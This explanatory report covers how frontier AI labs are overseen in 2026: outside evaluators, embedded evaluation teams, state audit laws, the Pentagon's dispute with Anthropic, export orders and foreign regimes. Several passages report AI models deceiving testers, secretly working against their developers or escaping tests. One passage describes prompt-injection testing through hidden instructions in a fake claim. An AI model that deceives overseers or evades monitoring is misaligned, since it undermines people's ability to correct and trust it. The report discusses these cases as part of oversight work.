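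Labs worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another trusted body could vouch for applicants, so that labs would not choose their own critics. Even a well-designed safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models or a lab's records of misuse.

Universities are also short of computing power, and shared public computing would help. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers can apply for computing, data and models. A bill in Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would make the resource permanent. The pilot relies partly on gifts from companies, including computing from Microsoft and Nvidia and model credits from OpenAI. With more public computing, a university team could train its own models and study open ones in depth, but it would still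 need OpenAI's permission to examine the internals of GPT-6 Astra.

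## What do consultancies, evaluators and auditors do?

A consultancy installs and secures AI systems for a client, an evaluator tests a model or studies its behaviour, and an auditor checks whether a company does what it says. Some firms do more than one of these jobs, sometimes for the same lab. Companies and journalists often use "evaluator", "assessor" and "auditor" interchangeably. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to show four such outside organisations unreleased models and internal records that university researchers rarely see.

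| | Consultancy | Evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How can the client use this model safely? | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Does the company keep its promises and obey the law? |
| Examples | Booz Allen, Deloitte, Accenture | METR, Irregular, Apollo Research | An Illinois law will require them from 2028 |
| Who pays | The agency or company that uses the model | Donors, the lab or a government | The lab |
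| Access | The client's systems, and the model through a cloud | Anything from a public model to training records | The lab's policies, records and staff |
| Who may publish | Usually the client | It depends on the contract, and labs often keep a right to remove secrets | Illinois will require publication |

### Consultancies

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to summarise claims. A consultancy might choose a model on an authorised cloud, connect it to the agency's files, limit which files it can open and log what it does. Before staff start using the model, the consultancy could try to hijack it with instructions hidden in a fake claim. The consultancy learns a lot about the agency's data but sees no more of the model's training than any other customer.

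In 2018 the US government gave Booz Allen Hamilton a six-year order worth up to $1.03 billion under CISA's programme for monitoring agencies' networks. The work covered agencies including NASA and the Treasury. In 2020 Deloitte won a contract worth up to $106 million to build a shared platform on which Defense Department teams could develop AI. CISA later chose Accenture's federal subsidiary and Cloudflare to run a service that stops agencies' computers from reaching known malicious addresses.

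The same firms also partner with the companies whose models they install. In November 2024, Meta named all three among the partners that would help bring its Llama models to US agencies. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would offer Claude to its own 470,000 employees. Two months later, Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group. It is still running, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

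Partnerships between consultancies and AI labs help agencies, because a consultancy with trained staff can install a model faster and call the lab when something breaks. But a consultancy that advises an agency on which model to buy may profit if the agency chooses its partner's model. Federal procurement rules restrict contractors from judging their own products or competing for work they helped to specify. These rules are less useful against a consultancy's general preference for its partner's model, because such a preference is hard to prove.

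Hiring consultancies also gives more people access to sensitive systems. Charles Littlejohn, a Booz Allen contractor at the US tax agency, stole the tax records of Trump and thousands of wealthy Americans and leaked them to journalists. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled its contracts with the firm because of the case.

Labs also hire consultancies. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude, with its safeguards removed, helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, some with Claude and others with only basic internet resources. Deloitte graded the plans, which is part of an evaluator's job, and Anthropic published the result. A few months later, Deloitte became one of Claude's largest customers.

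### Evaluators

METR has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs for years. Donors fund it, and it accepts no payment from the labs for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Labs do let it use their models for free. When METR investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 of free credits from the company, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

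In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. It tested internal models and could read the reasoning they wrote while they worked. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

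The security firm Irregular tests AI models' hacking ability and sells security work to labs. Investors put $80 million into it in 2025. Labs have described its findings in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models, so readers often get a summary of Irregular's work written by its customer.

Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, tests whether a model deceives people or secretly works against the instructions it is given. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived testers so often. Only Anthropic could decide whether to follow that advice. It said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released.

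Evaluators can also work for a government. In early 2025, the US institute that became CAISI chose Scale AI to develop tests with it. According to Scale's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, a developer could have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. A developer could therefore withhold a bad result from the government.

Even an honest evaluator with good access may miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, said the results become less reliable as testers move from one model to groups of agents.

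### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged that the company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained models. The first two tasks are closer to auditing than to testing. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

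Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September: Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Accenture, Faculty already tests models for leading labs and has worked for governments and defence organisations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but also says that pooled or government money should pay for evaluation in the long run. Stanciuc (2026) points out this awkward combination in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

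In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to ties like Accenture's with Anthropic, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. Accenture sells its clients help with Claude, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. But Accenture has about 799,000 employees and can afford to lose one client, whereas a small firm that depended on Anthropic's fees might find it harder to criticise the lab.

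METR's team started work inside Anthropic in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic worries that the design could leak, because evaluators may also work for its rivals. For the same reason, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports.

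Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None announced in October |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to level 2 | METR |

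At levels 2 and 3, the evaluator can publicly say that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio cannot do this in its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can keep up with a lab's internal documents while also designing their own tests. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get larger teams, rotating staff and methods developed over decades. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

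### How much can METR publish?

Two reports that METR published on 5 November illustrate how redaction works. METR produced them under an earlier arrangement with Anthropic, separate from the embedded team. Its researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the gain came from AI itself.

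In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the lab's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and said the public risk report understated how much the lab's work was speeding up.

This is evidence against the harshest view of METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the labs and too easy to remove. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and it works in a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove,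 but readers have to trust it to judge which relationships count as conflicts.

METR's reasoning is harder to check than its willingness to disagree. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

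McCandlish has a point, since publishing a faster way to build models could increase the risk METR was measuring. But Anthropic also gains commercially from the secrecy, and it makes the final decision about what to remove. A second evaluator with the same access could review disputed cuts without making the details public.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI did not sign its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire until 16 November. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this form of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

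Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the offer. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a lab that may want to buy it, even after refusing one offer.

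OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. When an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still thinks the partners are credible and the work is worth doing. A narrow study can also go deeper than a small team could with access to everything, so the pilots may find problems that a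 general inspection would miss.

Some people at OpenAI may hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an employee who read about the dismissals might ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question.

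### Auditors in Illinois and California

An auditor needs something to check a company against. Under the voluntary White House Accord, labs choose their own outside checkers. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

The audit duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Cooley explains. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

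A covered developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and manages its internal use of models. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's requirements for this framework, including whether it follows the framework. A cautious developer that made ambitious promises could therefore do worse in an audit than a careless one that promised little, although journalists and rivals can compare the published frameworks. A developer can also change its framework, but Skadden notes that it must publish any important change and the reason within 30 days.

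An Illinois law sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, with quarterly summaries for directors. Those summaries could help auditors, who otherwise depend heavily on what managers choose to show them.

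SB 813, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September, requires California's Government Operations Agency to certify *independent verification organisations* by 1 January 2028. These organisations will assess AI systems against state law. To qualify, an organisation must show that it has the right expertise and uses credible methods. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary, so a lab does not have to hire one.

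Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day, according to CIO Dive. It creates a state register of AI auditors. According to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters, auditors may not take or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. They must also refuse work if a financial or business relationship would likely impair their objectivity. Officials can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register. Under a rule like this, Accenture's business group with Anthropic would probably need close examination before Accenture could audit the lab.

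The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, and that a register without clear standards would encourage inconsistent or questionable audits and create distrust. Her objection is fair, but auditors are unlikely to develop standards if nobody hires them. When Illinois passed its law, the field had about a year and a half to prepare for the first audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

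### Lessons from financial audit

A company listed on a US stock exchange also pays its auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron, which had hidden huge debts, collapsed the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened the safeguards for financial audits. The act covers a listed company's accounts, but not outside evaluations of its AI models.

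| Safeguard | Financial audit of a US listed company | AI auditing and evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Independent directors choose | The lab chooses |
| Rotation | The lead partner must change every five years | No common rule. OpenAI's short pilots limit familiarity, but also what evaluators can learn |
| Other business | The auditor may not sell the client certain services, such as bookkeeping | State rules on conflicts of interest, but no general ban for voluntary evaluators |
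| Liability | Investors can sue a negligent or dishonest auditor in some cases | Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law |
| Oversight board | A national board inspects audit firms and can fine them | California can remove auditors from its register, but there is no national board |
| Standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | None that the whole field accepts |

The liability rules of financial auditing would be difficult to copy. If an auditor misses a false bank balance, an investor can often show what the balance should have been. An AI model might pass every reasonable test and still do something terrible a month later, and a small non-profit evaluator could not survive the lawsuit. It would be fairer to hold evaluators liable only for ignoring agreed procedures or hiding a finding, but the field would first have to agree on the procedures.

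Changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make a large difference. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and accurate auditors later earned more.

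Auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that pooled payment would work alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the change in payment. An inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but anyone who wanted to check METR's November findings would first need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

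## What can a government do when a company refuses?

The US government can stop buying a lab's products, restrict its exports and demand its documents, whereas an evaluator that loses access to a lab can only complain. In 2026 the government used all three powers against AI labs. It also asked OpenAI, without citing any legal power, to hold back a model, and OpenAI agreed. A lab may find it hard to refuse even a non-binding request from a government that is also its customer and regulator.

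### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Defense and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

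Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every contract for AI services, so other labs would face the same demand.

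Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both too dangerous to use and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

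### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argues that a commander cannot rely on a tool if its supplier may object to how it is used. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he argued on CNBC in November that the department's suppliers develop weapons, and that a model they cannot use for their work puts the supply chain at risk.

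Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Hegseth argued more broadly that the president and the public, not a technology company's unelected executives, should decide how the armed forces fight.

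Department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want either of the things Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions would limit the department little in practice, but a dispute over what counted as surveillance could still arise at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

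Anthropic replied that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible, and Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, including the one its executive had asked about. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

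The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could sabotage Claude. In March Michael warned that the company might shut the model off or change it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model after delivery, and that cloud providers and the department tested each new version before using it. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version. This concern is reasonable because tests can miss such behaviour, but it applies to every lab. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, but said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

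The Pentagon had a good case for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for treating Anthropic as a security threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
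|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that Hegseth had no power to make contractors give up unrelated business with it. Her ruling still allowed the department to stop buying Claude.

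The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of the 2018 law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

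On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Other labs have reason to worry about this reading, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour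 in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can use Claude for other customers, and other agencies can still buy it. A government-wide ban under the 2018 law would need separate orders from the Defense Secretary, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Lawfare adds that the government would first have to give Anthropic 30 days' notice and a chance to respond.

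### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

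US export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in California counts as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises such controls. Commerce can require a licence by writing to a single company, without first consulting the public. The act also exempts these decisions from much of the usual court review of agency action, so Anthropic would probably have found this order harder to challenge than the Pentagon's designation.

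By late June Commerce had allowed Mythos to return on a limited basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models. In the part of his letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to the models' current "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach the wrong users, but does not say what had changed. DW reports that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol.

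Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). With such a process, a lab would know in advance what it had to prove. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. These checks could prevent another complete shutdown, but a lab's foreign researchers still couldn't work on the affected model.

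### The White House's request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to federal agencies before its planned release in June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. They made the request less than two weeks after the export order. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June.

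Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the group. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. If Fortune's account is right, the arrangement was close to a licence.

Officials cited no law that required OpenAI to wait. Axios reported that when the restriction ended on 8 July, a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission. OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. No settlement terms have become public other than the end of the restriction.

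OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The Information reported that Sam Altman told employees a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. The government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* described cooperation in this period as not "all that voluntary".

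The administration's allies disagreed about the restrictions. David Sacks, who had led Trump's AI policy, warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Under the review framework the White House completed in August, a lab can plan for up to 30 days of government access, but it still has to guess what officials will do if it refuses.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

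The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A lab that advertised a safeguard it did not use, for example, could have deceived its customers.

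About two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it also asked for marketing material and planned to seek testimony from top executives, and that other AI companies may receive demands later.

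A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can then sue over what it finds or negotiate a settlement that changes the company's practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on law enforcement. A lab that discusses an incident with the Force may therefore be speaking to the head of an agency that is investigating it.

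### What each power can compel

| Government power | What it can make a company do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Accept the government's terms if it wants the contract | The company can decline the contract |
| Supply-chain designation | Stop supplying the department, directly or through contractors | It does not cover contractors' unrelated business |
| Export control | Get a licence before foreigners use a model | It does not directly ban use by Americans |
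| Investigation | Produce documents, answer questions and testify | The agency needs a court to enforce a demand, and further action to change the company's conduct |
| Emergency powers | Accept and prioritise orders for national defence | It is unclear whether this includes removing a model's safeguards |

The Defense Production Act would have been the most direct answer to Anthropic's refusal, but Hegseth never used it. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of a factory's other orders. It is much less certain that the government could use the act to make a lab retrain a model to do something the lab considers unsafe, because a court might treat the retrained model as a different product from the one the company normally sells.

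The designation and the export order affected more people than the law required. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the Pentagon's measures, and one partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Officials may therefore get results by announcing a measure, even if a court later limits it.

### What companies can do in return

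A lab can refuse to sell, but refusing can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

The lab's bargaining position also depends on its competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon another option. If every lab had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to use emergency powers.

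Suing can protect a company while a case continues, but it is slow and unpredictable. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her within a month, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. Anthropic might eventually win both cases, but by then the Pentagon may have replaced Claude, and neither court can make the department want to use it again.

AI specialists are scarce, which gives employees some influence. Engineers can refuse to work on a military project or leave for another lab, but their influence is weaker when other qualified people are willing to do the work. In Lin's case, 38 people from major AI companies also filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about dangerous uses of AI.

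Agencies' reliance on a model may be the strongest protection a lab has, though it lasts only until another lab offers a model good enough to replace it. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. In April, news reports said the NSA had begun using Mythos, so one part of the Defense Department was adopting an Anthropic model while another was trying to remove the company's products. Michael explained the difference by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and fix software flaws so well.

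### Does pressure make labs share more?

Pressure seems to have increased officials' access to models. Anthropic worked with Commerce to get the export order lifted. OpenAI later sent GPT-6 Astra through the voluntary federal review. But both labs had shared models with government testers for years, so some of this cooperation would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos in April while it was suing the government, which suggests a lab can cooperate on security without accepting all of an agency's terms.

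The same events gave labs reasons to share less or later. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to agencies, and the White House then asked it to delay the release. Anthropic had allowed government testers to attack Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, but Commerce still restricted both models within days. Early access helped officials assess the risks, but a lab that expects a delay or restriction may prefer to fix known problems before sharing a model.

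Pressure is also less useful if giving in does not end it, because the lab then has little reason to compromise. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have saved the company from punishment.

Labs may become especially reluctant to share doubts about their own models or customers. When Anthropic's executive asked how a contractor was using Claude, Michael treated the question as evidence of hostility. Security depends on such questions because a supplier may know about a weakness that the user is unaware of. Michael now leads the Force's committee on incident reporting, so he is helping to design the system through which Anthropic would report problems with Claude.

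## How do other countries arrange it?

The US government has mostly pressured labs through laws written for other purposes, such as procurement and export control. The European Union has a law on AI models themselves, and China requires companies to report software flaws to the state. Britain and Australia rely mainly on voluntary agreements with labs, although both require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents.

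| | Britain | EU | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | UK AISI, if the lab agrees | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | The developer, and the national institute if the lab agrees | The developer or a firm it hires, before a public service can register |
| Who must report? | Essential services and cloud providers, after serious incidents | Developers of the most capable models, after serious incidents | Infrastructure operators, after serious incidents | Makers of software and hardware, about flaws; network operators, after serious incidents |
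| Who sees the results? | The lab and the government | The Commission | The lab and the government | State bodies, including some linked to intelligence |
| What can the state enforce? | Reporting, but not model tests | Tests, fines, and limits on a model's sale | Reporting, but not model tests | Reporting, registration and fines |

### Britain

The UK's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet but has no legal power to demand a model, so it could not compel Anthropic to provide Mythos 5.1 when the company withheld it.

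Labs give UK AISI access under memoranda that are not legally binding. Anthropic signed one with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. OpenAI agreed to share technical information about its models' capabilities and security risks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind extended its partnership to include joint research, some of it on how to monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer. UK AISI sends its findings to the lab and to officials, and publishes some of them, as it did after Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network.

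The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defence and helps them during serious attacks. UK AISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the NCSC has to judge what the results mean for organisations such as hospitals and water companies. Their work overlaps when a model is good at hacking, because a test result may then be the first warning of a new kind of attack.

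Britain also funds longer-term research through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of public money. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, UK AISI, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Plexal, a London company, connects it with start-ups, and the American network equipment maker Cisco joined as an industry partner in 2025. The public funding is small for so many partners. LASR puts academics and intelligence staff on the same problems, which could help the academics choose useful subjects but could also limit what they publish.

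None of this requires a lab to report that its agent has escaped from a test. Cloud providers and operators of essential services must report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. In November 2025 ministers introduced a bill to extend such duties to large data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems, with a first notice due within 24 hours. A lab that rents its machines from another company could still fall outside these categories.

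### The European Union

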